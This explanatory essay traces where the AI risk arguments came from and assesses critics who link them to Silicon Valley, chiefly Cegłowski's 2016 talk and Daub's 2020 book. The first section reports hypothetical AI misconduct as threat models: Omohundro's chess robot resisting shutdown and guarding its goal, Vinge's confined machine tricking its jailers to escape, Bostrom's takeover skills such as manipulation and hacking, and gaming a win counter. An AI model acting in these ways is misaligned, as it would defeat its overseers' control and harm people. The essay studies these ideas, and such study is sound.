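# Where critics of AI risk say its arguments came from: Silicon Valley, Oxford and the published record

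## The AI risk arguments and where they were written

The AI risk arguments are a family of arguments that a machine much more intelligent than people could escape human control and destroy or disempower humanity. Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have put them forward since the early 1950s. Many critics address the reasoning, doubting that anyone can build such a machine or that it would behave as predicted. Some also ask what sort of people came up with the idea, and in what sort of place.

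Since 2016, critics of the AI risk arguments have published six accounts of where those arguments came from. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer and essayist; Adrian Daub, a scholar of literature at Stanford University; Adam Becker, a science writer trained in astrophysics; and the philosopher Alice Crary each wrote one. The philosopher Émile P. Torres wrote the other two, one alone and one with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. The writers often mention Silicon Valley, the technology region south of San Francisco, but do not all give it the same role.

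Philosophers call the method genealogical critique, which means criticizing an idea through its history, including who produced it, in what setting and for what purposes. The famous model is Friedrich Nietzsche's *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887). Nietzsche argued that Christian ethics grew out of resentment and left readers to think less of it, without trying to refute it point by point. A genealogy of AI risk works in much the same way. People have long disputed whether an idea's origin has any bearing on its truth, but an account of that origin is a factual claim that can be checked. For most of the AI risk arguments, there is a record of who wrote them, where, and who employed the writer at the time.

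### The four arguments

The oldest of the arguments is the intelligence explosion, the claim that once machines can design machines, progress will escape the control of the people who started it. The mathematician Alan Turing made part of this argument. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), he spoke on a BBC radio discussion programme against the view that no machine can do your thinking for you. He expected machines, once they had begun to think, to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long and at some stage to take control. He returned to the worry in *Can digital computers think?* (1951), a talk on another BBC station. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes Turing's view in that talk that even if people kept the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", the species would feel greatly humbled.

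Turing lacked a mechanism, and I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked under him on German ciphers at Bletchley Park, supplied one. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could design a better one still, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to explain how to control it.

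Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. A machine that can improve its own design sets off an explosion only if the designers get cleverer at least as fast as further improvement gets harder, and Good gave no reason to assume they would. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who made the idea famous as "the Singularity", did consider how it might fail. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) allowed that performance would level off and prevent a runaway if nobody managed to automate the design work behind better hardware. He did not expect this. He predicted superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, listed human extinction among the possible results, and argued that locking the machine up would not help. He compared the machine to a person shut in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time,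 he wrote, the prisoner would surely find some "helpful advice" to offer the jailers that also led to escape.

Fears of a runaway machine assume that great intelligence doesn't necessarily bring wisdom or kindness. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defends this assumption in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he named the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can, in principle, go with more or less any final goal. His best-known illustration comes from a 2003 paper, in which a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips converts the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

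Bostrom put the point more plainly in an interview, Fitch's *Letter from Utopia*. He said "empathy" covers two abilities, reading what other people think and feel, and caring about it. Psychopaths often have plenty of the first and little of the second. He expected a very advanced AI to read people well, but thought the caring "presumably will not be there unless we succeed at designing it". That last remark goes further than the orthogonality thesis, which concerns what is possible. Someone could accept the thesis and still think that the machines people actually build, from human data and for human customers, will mostly turn out decent.

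Why would a machine with some harmless aim be dangerous at all? Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, gave the standard answer. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that nearly every goal gives a capable system the same handful of subsidiary goals. He called them drives, by which he meant tendencies that will be there unless designers explicitly counteract them. When he presented the paper he used a chess-playing robot, and the transcript he posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the reasoning in a few steps:

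- The robot picks whatever actions are most likely to win it chess games. How its builders made it does not matter.
- A robot that someone has switched off wins no games. By its own standard, then, being switched off is about the worst thing that can happen, and it will act to prevent it.
- If someone altered its goal, all its later behaviour would serve the new goal and not chess. So it will guard the goal.
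- Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, chess included. It will try to get more of them, and nothing in a love of chess makes it mind who gets hurt.

The result, he told the audience, would be something like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

Omohundro's argument about the robot draws on economics. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is. Under the expected utility theorem, which Omohundro traced to John von Neumann, an agent must act as though it were maximising the average value of some such function or else be open to exploitation. His example was an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, burning fuel, and end up no better off by its own preferences. Omohundro inferred that a system able to rewrite itself would remove such flaws and come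 to resemble the rational agent of the textbooks. He admitted exceptions. For instance, a system might gain by changing its goals so that it would take revenge even at a loss to itself, and showing the change to its rivals to deter them. The bigger question is how far any given AI system resembles the agent in the theorem, since a system that does not plan towards goals in the world has no reason to defend them. Bostrom's 2012 paper presented a more general form of the argument, under the name instrumental convergence.

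The fourth argument is that the natural remedy, giving the machine the right goal, is extremely hard to carry out. Good had suggested this remedy before his famous paper, in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). There he described the "explosion", said that it might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and advised giving the machines "the aim of serving human beings", but he did not develop the advice. The self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky did most to develop the argument that it is hard to follow. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, tried to design a reliably benevolent AI and catalogued the ways in which an artificial mind might differ from a human one. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gave up on writing human values down directly and proposed that the machine instead work out what people would want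 if they knew more and thought faster, and act on that. In 2008 he restated the problem for a wider readership in a book chapter. Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* reproduces the summary of that chapter from the leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which says that designers should build in a desire not to harm humans from the start and expect their own designs to have flaws.

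Omohundro's chess robot is a small example of the difficulty. If its builders tell it to maximise a running count of its wins, it can raise the number without playing chess. Omohundro thought the solution was to define the goal by what happens in the world, not by the counter. That works for chess, where everyone agrees on what a win is, but nobody has a comparable rule for human welfare. Vinge was pessimistic for another reason. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, so competition would favour builders who left them out.

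The arguments depend on one another. An intelligence explosion that produced a reliably kind machine would be very good news, and a machine of average ability whose only goal was to make paperclips would do little harm. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) combined all four, and many readers know them from it. By then, people with very different jobs had been developing the arguments for more than sixty years.

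### Authors, workplaces and venues

Set out by date, with each author's workplace when the piece appeared, the main statements are these:

| Year | Author | Workplace | Venue | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Turing | University of Manchester | BBC radio | Machines outstrip people and take control |
| 1959 | Good | Royal Naval Scientific Service, UK | Research lecture, IBM, New York State | Explosion; need for the right aim |
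| 1965 | Good | Trinity College, Oxford, and Atlas Computer Laboratory | *Advances in Computers*, Academic Press | Intelligence explosion |
| 1993 | Vinge | San Diego State University | NASA-sponsored symposium | Runaway; failure of confinement |
| 2001 | Yudkowsky | Singularity Institute, Atlanta | The institute's own publication | Designing benevolent goals |
| 2003 | Bostrom | University of Oxford | Edited volume on decision making | Paperclip example |
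| 2004 | Yudkowsky | Singularity Institute, Atlanta | The institute's own publication | Extrapolating human values |
| 2008 | Omohundro | Self-Aware Systems, Palo Alto | Conference in Memphis; IOS Press | Drives to self-protection and resources |
| 2008 | Yudkowsky | Singularity Institute, Silicon Valley | *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Oxford University Press | Restatement of the values problem |
| 2012 | Bostrom | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | *Minds and Machines* | Orthogonality; instrumental convergence |
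| 2014 | Bostrom | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Book, Oxford University Press | All four arguments together |

Two of the eleven pieces came from Bay Area workplaces. The region's influence is greater than that count suggests, because one of the four arguments comes more or less whole from Omohundro's paper and Yudkowsky's writing is the main source of another. But both Bay Area pieces came out more than forty years after Good had described the intelligence explosion to an audience at IBM.

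Printed addresses can also mislead. Yudkowsky and the internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins founded the Singularity Institute in Atlanta, Georgia, in 2000, and Wikipedia's article *Singularity Institute* (2011) dates its move to Silicon Valley to early 2005. Yet the copies of the 2001 and 2004 texts now in circulation carry the imprint "San Francisco", because the institute reissued them from California under its later name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Readers who rely on the title page will credit the Bay Area with two works from Georgia. The institute also announced a draft of the 2001 text on a mailing list that was not tied to any one place, run by the Extropians, an organised group of enthusiasts for improving human beings through technology.

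If anything, Vinge's row errs the other way. He worked in San Diego, which is in California but hundreds of miles from Silicon Valley. His bibliography, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, lists an opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983 as his first statement of the idea in print. But a slightly changed version of the 1993 essay ran that winter in *Whole Earth Review*, a Bay Area counterculture magazine where he had one of his most receptive editors.

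Good's and Omohundro's arguments both have mixed origins, although Good's looks purely Oxford and Omohundro's purely Silicon Valley.

The byline of the 1965 paper gives Good's affiliations as Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, a publicly funded computing centre at Chilton in Berkshire. The paper appeared in a respectable venue, on pages 31 to 88 of the sixth volume of an academic series. A note on its first page dates the first draft to April 1963 and the amended version to May 1964, and traces the material to talks at the University of California, Los Angeles, in October 1962 and at an engineers' meeting the following January. Good's curriculum vitae, hosted by Virginia Tech (2004), lists him from 1962 to 1964 as a consultant to the Communications Research Division of the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American defence research organisation, and he thanks one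 of its staff for typing the paper. MacTutor's biography, *Irving John Good*, also dates his return to England to 1964. Good was therefore working at Oxford when the paper came out, but he drafted most of it in the United States while working for the defence establishment.

According to the same curriculum vitae, after Bletchley Park and a spell at Manchester he worked from 1948 to 1959 at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and then at the Admiralty's research laboratory. If a setting shaped his thinking, it was most likely wartime and Cold War government science, in Britain and America. The 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival "depends on the early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine, so he was not predicting doom.

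Omohundro's paper, by contrast, was a Silicon Valley product, even though he presented it at a university. He wrote it in Palo Alto, which is in Silicon Valley on even the narrowest definition, while working at his own company, Self-Aware Systems. He posted it on his website in November 2007 and revised it in January. On 3 March 2008 he presented a ten-minute version at a workshop at the University of Memphis, held after the first academic conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines able to do most or all of the intellectual work that people can do. An academic press published the proceedings.

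Whether the arguments came from Oxford or Silicon Valley is fairly clear for 1965, but after 2008 the two places become hard to separate. In December 2012 Omohundro gave a keynote on the risks of AGI at a conference in Oxford, as he records in *Oxford keynote on Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*. The host was Bostrom's research centre, the Future of Humanity Institute, whose publication list includes a lot of joint work with researchers in California. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote a chapter together for a Cambridge University Press handbook in 2014. In the same year MIRI published a short book by the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong, and in 2015 Armstrong and Yudkowsky wrote a paper with two others on building AI systems that accept correction.

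### What "it comes from Silicon Valley" can mean

Strictly speaking, Silicon Valley is the strip of towns south of San Francisco. Critics often use the name for the whole Bay Area, including San Francisco and Berkeley, and sometimes for the technology industry anywhere. Under the last definition, a lecture that Good, a British government scientist, gave at IBM in New York State in 1958 would count as Silicon Valley, so it seems worth asking which sense a critic intends.

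"Comes from" can also mean that the authors wrote the arguments in Silicon Valley. Bylines, employment records and dates settle this historical claim, provided that someone checks more than the title page. It is true of Omohundro and of Yudkowsky's later work, but false of Turing, Good, Vinge and Bostrom.

It can also mean that people there took the arguments up: they read them, repeated them, paid for research on them and founded companies with them in mind. The evidence for this is what readers and funders did, generally after the arguments were written. In the interview with Fitch, Bostrom said his 2014 book had achieved one of its aims, drawing attention to the problem, since "some technical people, some funders" and other influential figures in AI now took it seriously. Even if all of them had offices in Palo Alto, the book would still be the work of a philosopher at Oxford. Uptake may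 well matter more than authorship to someone who wants to know why an idea has money and power behind it, but it doesn't show who thought of the idea.

The claim can also mean that the arguments express Silicon Valley's culture, regardless of who wrote them or where. This is the most interesting version of the claim and by far the hardest to test, because knowing where the arguments were written can't confirm or refute it. A critic who makes it has to describe that culture, point to it in the arguments themselves, and give some reason to think it belongs to Silicon Valley in particular rather than to engineers, economists or clever young men in general.

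Omohundro's talk shows how ambiguous the evidence of an argument's origins can be. Arguing that designers will not manage to stop machines from improving themselves, he mentioned that human self-improvement was already an $8 billion industry. The joke sounds Californian, but the argument doesn't depend on it. The argument is built on mid-century economic theory, which he credited to von Neumann and the later economists who extended it.

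In a passage he had finished by May 1964, Good asked what an ultraintelligent machine might be worth. He took an estimate of the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world, at least 100,000 million pounds, and proposed pricing the machine at a million times that, a "megakeynes". He then considered how much money one could realistically raise, and worried that it might be hard to get any of it "without first building the machine". Good was treating intelligence as a commodity, with a huge valuation and a funding gap before there was a product, and a reader who didn't know the date would probably place the passage in Palo Alto decades later.

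## Cegłowski's 2016 talk on superintelligence

The earliest of the six accounts is a humorous conference talk. Maciej Cegłowski spoke for 45 minutes on 29 October 2016 at Web Camp Zagreb, a web developers' conference in Croatia, and afterwards posted the text on his website. He called the talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (Cegłowski, 2016), taking the main title from the book he was criticising, Bostrom's, which he described as a synthesis of the "alarmist view of AI".

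Cegłowski opened by recalling that in 1945 someone on the American atomic bomb project asked whether a test might set the atmosphere on fire, since two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release a great deal of energy. Physicists at Los Alamos calculated that there was a comfortable margin of safety. He said they could trust the answer because the laws of nuclear reactions were simple and well understood. He did not think anyone understood minds nearly so well, and towards the end of the talk he compared present-day theorists of mind to seventeenth-century alchemists.

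### Six premises and two kinds of objection

Cegłowski began by laying out what he thought Bostrom's argument needed:

1. Thinking minds exist, so they are possible.
2. The brain is an ordinary, if very complicated, arrangement of matter, and electronics could in principle do what it does.
3. Many kinds of mind are possible, and no physical law caps intelligence at the human level.
4. Computers can still get much smaller and faster before they reach physical limits.
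5. An artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics, so it could redesign itself without spending years at school.
6. Whatever its goals, an AI would want to improve itself, and would go on doing so.

Together these lead to runaway self-improvement. Cegłowski illustrated this with a robot whose builders want it to be funny. It learns to help with its own redesign, rewrites itself over a weekend, and on Monday greets the researchers with a joke so good that they die laughing. The rest of humanity dies the same way, and the robot sets off across the galaxy to find other species to amuse. He called this a caricature, but it keeps the main feature of the paperclip story, which is that the machine has no ill will toward anyone.

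He then described two ways to judge a strange but persuasive argument. In his example, people in robes come to the door and explain that a UFO will arrive in two years. The inside view is to ask how they know and follow their reasoning to its conclusion. The outside view is to notice the robes, the remote compound and the way they speak in unison, and conclude that they are a cult, however good their argument sounds.

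The serious case for the outside view is that some people are too easily persuaded, and Cegłowski counted himself among them. When he lived in Vermont, he would listen to Art Bell, a radio host who interviewed conspiracy theorists, while driving home at night. Sometimes he pulled over under a streetlight, sure that a UFO was about to abduct him. He called the remedy "epistemic learned helplessness", a phrase he borrowed from the blogger Scott Alexander. As a young man, Alexander had found one crank history after another convincing, though they contradicted each other, and he decided that his own conviction was not much evidence that a theory was true.

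The terms come from psychology, where the outside view had a narrower meaning. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* traces them to a 1993 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo on risk taking. A builder who uses the outside view to estimate how long a new kitchen will take ignores the plans and looks up how long the last twenty kitchens took. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) complained that people had stretched the phrase to cover almost anything, including the feeling that an idea sounds like science fiction or a doomsday cult. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses still involved a set of comparable cases, and thought the looser uses gained credibility from the strict one's reputation.

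Cegłowski argued mostly by loose comparison. He likened belief in superintelligence to a cult, a religion and communist propaganda, but he didn't count how often similar predictions had failed. He could have done so, since predictions of the end of the world have a very poor record. But scientists' worries about their own inventions are also a comparable set of cases, and they include his story about whether an atomic bomb would ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. Physicists settled that question by working through the details.

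### What he places where

The remote compound is one of the things that give the UFO believers away, and Silicon Valley does a similar job in parts of the talk. Cegłowski made eleven remarks that tie the AI risk arguments, the people who believe them or his own outlook to a place:

| Remark | Part of the talk | What it places, and where |
|---|---|---|
| "Silicon Valley investors and billionaires" | Opening | People the argument has persuaded, along with Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk |
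| "the most unabashedly American premise" | Premises | The idea that an AI would want to improve itself |
| "good old American values" | Exposition | Yudkowsky's proposal for what an AI should aim at |
| "Slavic Pessimism" | Inside objections | The expectation that people will build anything badly |
| The same arguments "under communism" | Outside objections | Putting off present comfort for the sake of the future |
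| "I live in California" | Outside objections | Cegłowski himself, in a rich industry with poverty around it |
| Joi Ito on students at MIT | Outside objections | Young, mostly white and male programmers in Massachusetts who hope AI will sort out politics |
| An "American plutocrat" | Outside objections | Someone, probably Musk, paying coders to hack the simulation we supposedly live in |
| "truly crazy projects" in Silicon Valley | Outside objections | What people there do "under the cover of money" |
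| "AI believers in Silicon Valley" | Outside objections | People who behave as they imagine a superintelligence would, above all Sam Altman |
| Eastern bloc against English-language science fiction | Outside objections | Understanding of the limits of utopia in the East, and naivety in America and Britain |

Seven of the eleven belong to the outside part. The lines about an American premise and American values come earlier, when Cegłowski was explaining the argument and had not yet raised any objections.

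The text of the talk never mentions Oxford or I. J. Good. Cegłowski credited the argument to Bostrom, whom he introduced only as "the philosopher". He also said that the mathematician Roger Penrose, another Oxford academic, would reject the second premise, again without saying where he worked. He mentioned Britain once, for its science fiction. None of this is false, and a 45-minute talk to web developers doesn't need a bibliography. Still, a listener who heard about Silicon Valley, America and California, but not where Bostrom worked, could easily assume the argument came from there.

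### Self-improvement as an American premise

Cegłowski called the sixth premise, that an AI would improve itself, his favourite because it was so American, and illustrated it with the motivational speaker Tony Robbins. He was joking about self-help culture, but the comparison is worth taking literally because it offers a strong example to anyone who thinks the AI risk arguments express an American or Californian temperament.

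The premise conflates two claims, that a clever enough machine could design a better one and that it would want to. The claim about ability is Good's. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* describes him as a British mathematician and marks his 1965 paper on a map of Oxford, but he drafted most of it in the United States while consulting for a defence research organisation. "American" is therefore not entirely wrong, though that setting has very little to do with Tony Robbins.

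Good wrote only a few lines about a machine's motives. He mentioned a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to be out of a job. He answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually, by acquiring new equipment, until nobody would recognise it. He also found it curious that people seldom discussed the intelligence explosion outside science fiction, which gives some support to Cegłowski's suspicion that novels have strongly influenced the whole subject.

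The claim that a machine would want to improve itself has clearer American origins. Omohundro, then working in Palo Alto, argued in a November 2007 talk that any sufficiently advanced AI would want to do so. He reasoned that a goal-driven system picks the actions that best serve its goals, and that it would value self-improvement very highly because the benefits last for its entire future. Omohundro, one of the people Cegłowski was joking about, compared this to the human self-improvement industry in Memphis in March 2008, eight years before Cegłowski did.

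But the joke also changes the premise. Cegłowski says the AI is "going to want to be a better AI", as if self-improvement were a goal in itself. Omohundro treats it as a means, since his chess machine improves itself to win more games. Matthew Gray made a related objection in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), a reply written for MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. He pointed out that Bostrom says only that self-improvement, where feasible, is a useful step towards many goals, not that every general intelligence will want to improve itself.

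Cegłowski did object to the premise itself. He said the smartest person he had ever met was a roommate who lay around smoking and playing World of Warcraft, and that an AI might be equally unambitious. Gray partly agreed, because people are not maximisers and perhaps engineers can build AI systems with limited ambitions too. But "maximise this" is easier to specify than laziness, and companies earn more from systems that solve more problems. The dispute is over what people will build and what training will produce, and where the people in the argument live or come from does not help settle it.

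The best evidence against the label "American" is a long passage that Gray quotes in the same reply from *The Investigation*, a 1959 novel by the Polish science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem, whom Cegłowski recommended as the cure for such ideas. A character explains that an arms race will eventually push both sides into handing command to electronic brains. The side with the bigger brain wins, just as a chess computer that looks ten moves ahead beats one that looks eight. Parliaments stop debating what the brains ask for, because any delay helps the enemy, and human control shrinks as the machines' knowledge grows. When his listener guesses that such a brain, ready for its next step, will demand more capability, the character replies that "first it demands its own expansion".

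Lem's Polish novel described a runaway machine with a motive six years before Good's paper came out. The passage shows that someone who had not been to California could imagine a machine that wants to grow, though Gray added that it doesn't show Lem would have endorsed the position.

The line about "good old American values" is harder to defend. Cegłowski applied it to Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI act on people's extrapolated wishes, including what they would want if they "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky worked in Atlanta at the time, but the proposal is a way to avoid choosing the AI's values. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky wrote that the good guys do not build an AI around things the programmers happen to like, such as libertarianism or socialism. He called this the first, middle and last thing he says about friendly AI. Cegłowski didn't argue that expecting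 everyone's wishes to converge takes an American sort of optimism, and that optimism could as fairly be attributed to the European Enlightenment.

Omohundro would have suited the joke much better. In his 2007 talk, he told the audience that they were more or less in the position of the Founding Fathers of the United States, and proposed a kind of constitution for people and machines. His example of irrational preferences was an agent driving in circles between San Francisco, Palo Alto and Berkeley. He later presented the same argument in Memphis using different cities.

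### Silicon Valley in the outside objections

When Cegłowski turned to the outside view, he asked what kind of person you become if you sincerely believe the arguments about superintelligence. Most of what follows is about the effects of the belief. He said it makes people grandiose, hungry for data, careless of present suffering and inclined to think they are Batman. An argument about where the belief came from has to go in the opposite direction, from the people to the idea.

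His objection to grandiosity is an example. He argues that Bostrom's numbers for future lives are so large that, even multiplied by a tiny probability, they outweigh every other cause, so it stops being rational for a believer to work on malaria or war. He then told his Croatian audience that people had used the same arguments "against us under communism", when fixing the world had to come first and comfort would follow later. The comparison also weakens any claim that this habit of mind is Californian, because he had already met it in the Eastern bloc. He turned next to California, where he saw the result in a rich industry that did nothing for the poor people around it.

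The part of the talk on "AI cosplay", as Cegłowski called it, has the most to do with Silicon Valley. Bostrom's book names six skills that an AI would need for a takeover: amplifying its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Cegłowski said that Silicon Valley's believers in superintelligence seem to be working through this list themselves. His favourite example was Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Altman had set teams to work on reinventing cities, and Cegłowski said he was also doing secret political work to swing the 2016 election.

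If this is right, people in Silicon Valley took up a list that a philosopher had written at Oxford. But the only evidence is one named man and the impressions of someone who lives nearby, and ambitious investors existed long before Bostrom's book. Altman and Musk had helped to found the AI company OpenAI less than a year earlier, partly out of concern about the dangers of AI. That is better evidence, but Cegłowski, oddly, named both men without mentioning it.

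Near the end of the talk, Cegłowski came closest to a real claim about where the arguments came from. He compared believers to nine-year-olds in a backyard tent who shine a torch, see their own shadows on the canvas and take them for a monster. In this comparison, the machine they fear is based on themselves. He described a feedback loop between how intelligent people imagine a godlike intelligence would behave and how they choose to behave themselves.

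Cegłowski's explanation fits Omohundro at a stretch, but it doesn't explain how Good or Bostrom came to the idea of a dangerous superintelligence, since neither was part of Silicon Valley. It could well explain why the idea appeals to technology executives. One test would be whether they accept the argument more readily than equally well-informed people in other lines of work, but Cegłowski offered no evidence of that kind. The only outsider he quoted on the culture was Joi Ito, who then ran the MIT Media Lab. Ito was talking about students in Massachusetts and their hope that AI would take care of politics, which is nearly the opposite of fearing it.

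Most of the objections, including all eleven of the inside ones, would be just as strong without the place names. "Slavic pessimism" is about webcams that nobody can secure and about Ethereum, a system for writing contracts as computer code, where a design flaw let someone drain tens of millions of dollars. A Californian could make the same point. Gray accepted much of it, and said that sensible safety research tries to avoid having to "solve ethics" or get everything right first time. Another inside objection, that Hawking, though brilliant, could not persuade a cat to get into a carrier, doesn't depend on place either.

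Among the outside objections, the comparisons to religion and to string theory also hold up, but the complaint about power does so least well. Cegłowski ended by saying that the industry had built a powerful system of social control and left it to people distracted by "a crazy idea". That matters only if the believers are in charge, and in 2016 many of the people in charge did work in Silicon Valley. But the complaint is about who adopted the idea, so it would be just as strong wherever Bostrom had written his book.

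### Replies and retellings

Gray divided the talk into 22 objections, eleven inside and eleven outside, and answered each. He attacked the outside view itself, but did not dispute where the arguments came from. A clown who says that two and two make four is as easy to insult as one who says they make five, so the insult doesn't help to tell them apart. Showing that the claim leads to a contradiction works only against the clown who is wrong. "It comes from Silicon Valley" has the same weakness as the insult, because a critic could say it of a true warning as easily as of a false one.

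The Art Bell story suggests a reply to this. A listener who knows he lacks the skill to find the contradiction has to judge the argument some other way. He might go by where it came from, if ideas popular in Silicon Valley turned out to be false unusually often. Cegłowski gave examples of odd beliefs there, such as the expectation of Ray Kurzweil, then a Google employee, that he would never die, but a few examples don't show how often ideas popular there are false.

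Gray also argued that appearances favour the people who worry about AI, and listed ten researchers with their employers to show that they were not cranks. The list is also relevant to geography, though he didn't offer it for that purpose. Two of the ten employers, the University of California, Berkeley, and OpenAI, are in the Bay Area, while others include Cornell, Imperial College London and the University of Toronto. Gray doubted that people interested in the problem differ much in character from other programmers, engineers and mathematicians. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* goes further and dismisses both Yudkowsky's personality and the politics of the AI world as not worth the reader's time when the question is whether humanity is heading for extinction.

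The talk drew 580 comments on the forum Hacker News in December 2016 and 248 in November 2018, and the user thoughtpeddler (2026) posted it there again on 1 June 2026. A fair amount of the new thread is about whether people can outrun horses. One reader called the argument about Einstein's cat "hilariously bad" because cat owners get their cats into carriers all the time. Two others quoted passages they liked, one on Altman and one on Lem and the Eastern bloc.

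Not everyone who retold the talk accurately reported what it said about where the idea came from. Roblog's *Superintelligence* (2021) repeats the sentence about investors and billionaires word for word. The web developer Baldur Bjarnason, in *Superintelligence* (2023), instead quoted the line about religion and added only "From 2016. Still accurate". The novelist Cory Doctorow, recommending the talk in Boing Boing while it was still recent, wrote that Cegłowski had spent his 45 minutes "delving into the origin of the idea", but apart from the quotation from Yudkowsky, the talk contains almost no history of the argument before Bostrom's book. Doctorow's own explanation was that a shrinking, ever richer elite uses the story of AI to make inequality look natural and even beneficial.

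Boing Boing returned to the talk in June 2026 with *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?*, which describes its subject as the Bostrom paperclip scenario "beloved in Silicon Valley". Cegłowski had said that a number of investors and billionaires there found the argument persuasive. Boing Boing's wording extends this to the whole region and suggests fondness for the scenario rather than being persuaded by a warning. The sentence names Bostrom, again without mentioning Oxford, and Silicon Valley is the only place in it.

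## Daub's 2020 book on the ideas of Silicon Valley

Cegłowski mentioned Silicon Valley mostly in asides, but Adrian Daub wrote a book about how people there think. Daub teaches comparative literature and German at Stanford and lives in San Francisco. In *What Tech Calls Thinking*, Daub (2020) argues that the ideas the technology industry presents as new are mostly old ones, which it has simplified and separated from the people who first worked them out. He introduces his subject as "a place that likes to pretend its ideas don't have any history", and in the next sentence he refers to "the tech industry". So by Silicon Valley he means the industry as a whole, and his examples range from Uber to Pixar films.

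Daub objects that these ideas help powerful people blur differences that matter politically. A ride-hailing company calls its drivers contractors, for instance, and a social network calls itself a platform so that nobody holds it responsible as a publisher. Daub thinks the companies talk this way partly to protect their profits and partly to avoid noticing a conflict between what they do and what they believe about themselves. He isn't trying to refute the ideas, and the reviewer for City Journal (2020), who disliked the book, quotes him as saying that they are "not wrong".

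### Seven words and where they came from

Each of the seven chapters takes a favourite word or theme of the industry: dropping out, content, genius, communication, desire, disruption and failure.

The first is the story of the founder who drops out of college to change the world. The phrase "drop out" belongs to the 1960s, when the psychologist Timothy Leary, whom Daub also cites, told young people to turn on, tune in and drop out. In the industry's version, dropping out no longer carries the same risk. Clayton Trutor, summarising the chapter in The American Spectator's *Big Tech’s Big Utopian Lies*, writes that the famous dropouts had got into elite colleges, met investors through them, and had wealthy families to support them if they failed. The industry's praise of failure also departs from its source. "Fail better" comes from a late and very bleak prose piece by Samuel Beckett in which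 nobody goes on to succeed.

Daub connects Silicon Valley's idea of genius to Ayn Rand, the novelist whose heroes are brilliant individuals held back by mediocre crowds. He sees her influence in Elon Musk's public image and in *The Incredibles*, a children's film in which a superhero father grumbles that people keep inventing new ways to celebrate mediocrity.

The chapter on content starts from the slogan "the medium is the message", coined by Marshall McLuhan, a professor of English in Toronto. He meant that television itself changes people more than any particular programme does. Daub thinks the industry turned this into a ranking of jobs, in which building the platform is the serious work and filling it is left to other people, preferably unpaid. *The Shallowness of What Tech Calls Thinking* (Current Affairs, 2021), a review of the book, retells one of his cases, a lawsuit by prolific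 Yelp reviewers who argued that they were employees. The court threw the suit out and the tech press mocked it. On communication, Daub writes that "The troll plays the instrument the way it's meant to be played." He argues that online trolls understand social networks more than they abuse them, because the networks depend on provoked reactions.

"Desire" has the strongest connection to Silicon Valley of any chapter. René Girard, a French literary scholar, held that people want things because other people want them, and that this brings them into conflict. He taught at Stanford, where the investor Peter Thiel was a student. But Girard published the core of the theory in 1961, while teaching in Baltimore, and moved to Stanford twenty years later.

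Some of the sources are Californian. The Esalen Institute, a New Age retreat at Big Sur, on the coast south of San Francisco, taught that people could expand their potential and design their own lives. Trutor notes that self-help teachers and computing pioneers on the West Coast had been in contact since the 1960s, and that both founders of Apple had ties to Esalen in the 1970s. Daub also goes back to two much older American traditions. One is the tent revival, a travelling Protestant meeting at which sinners repent in public, and the other is predestination, the doctrine that God has already chosen whom to save.

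The publisher also lists the German philosopher Martin Heidegger among the sources, which is a little misleading. Daub took his title from Heidegger's *What Is Called Thinking?* but seems to use him mainly as a standard that the industry fails to meet. The City Journal reviewer found it odd that a book so concerned with where ideas come from leaves out Heidegger's Nazi past. The criticism is fair, but the reviewer also assumes that a thinker's history counts against the thought, and that assumption is what makes people uneasy about genealogies of ideas.

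### How it works on "disruption"

Disruption is the best example of the method. In a start-up's pitch, an old industry has grown lazy, a young company upends it with better technology, customers benefit, and anyone who objects is defending the past.

Daub traces this back to Karl Marx, who wrote with Friedrich Engels in 1848 that capitalism survives only by constantly overturning its own ways of producing things. The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter, by then at Harvard, took up the idea in 1942 and called the process "creative destruction". Both men were describing an entire economic system rather than promoting individual companies. Schumpeter admired entrepreneurs, but he didn't think capitalism could survive. He expected big firms to turn innovation into routine office work, and socialism to follow.

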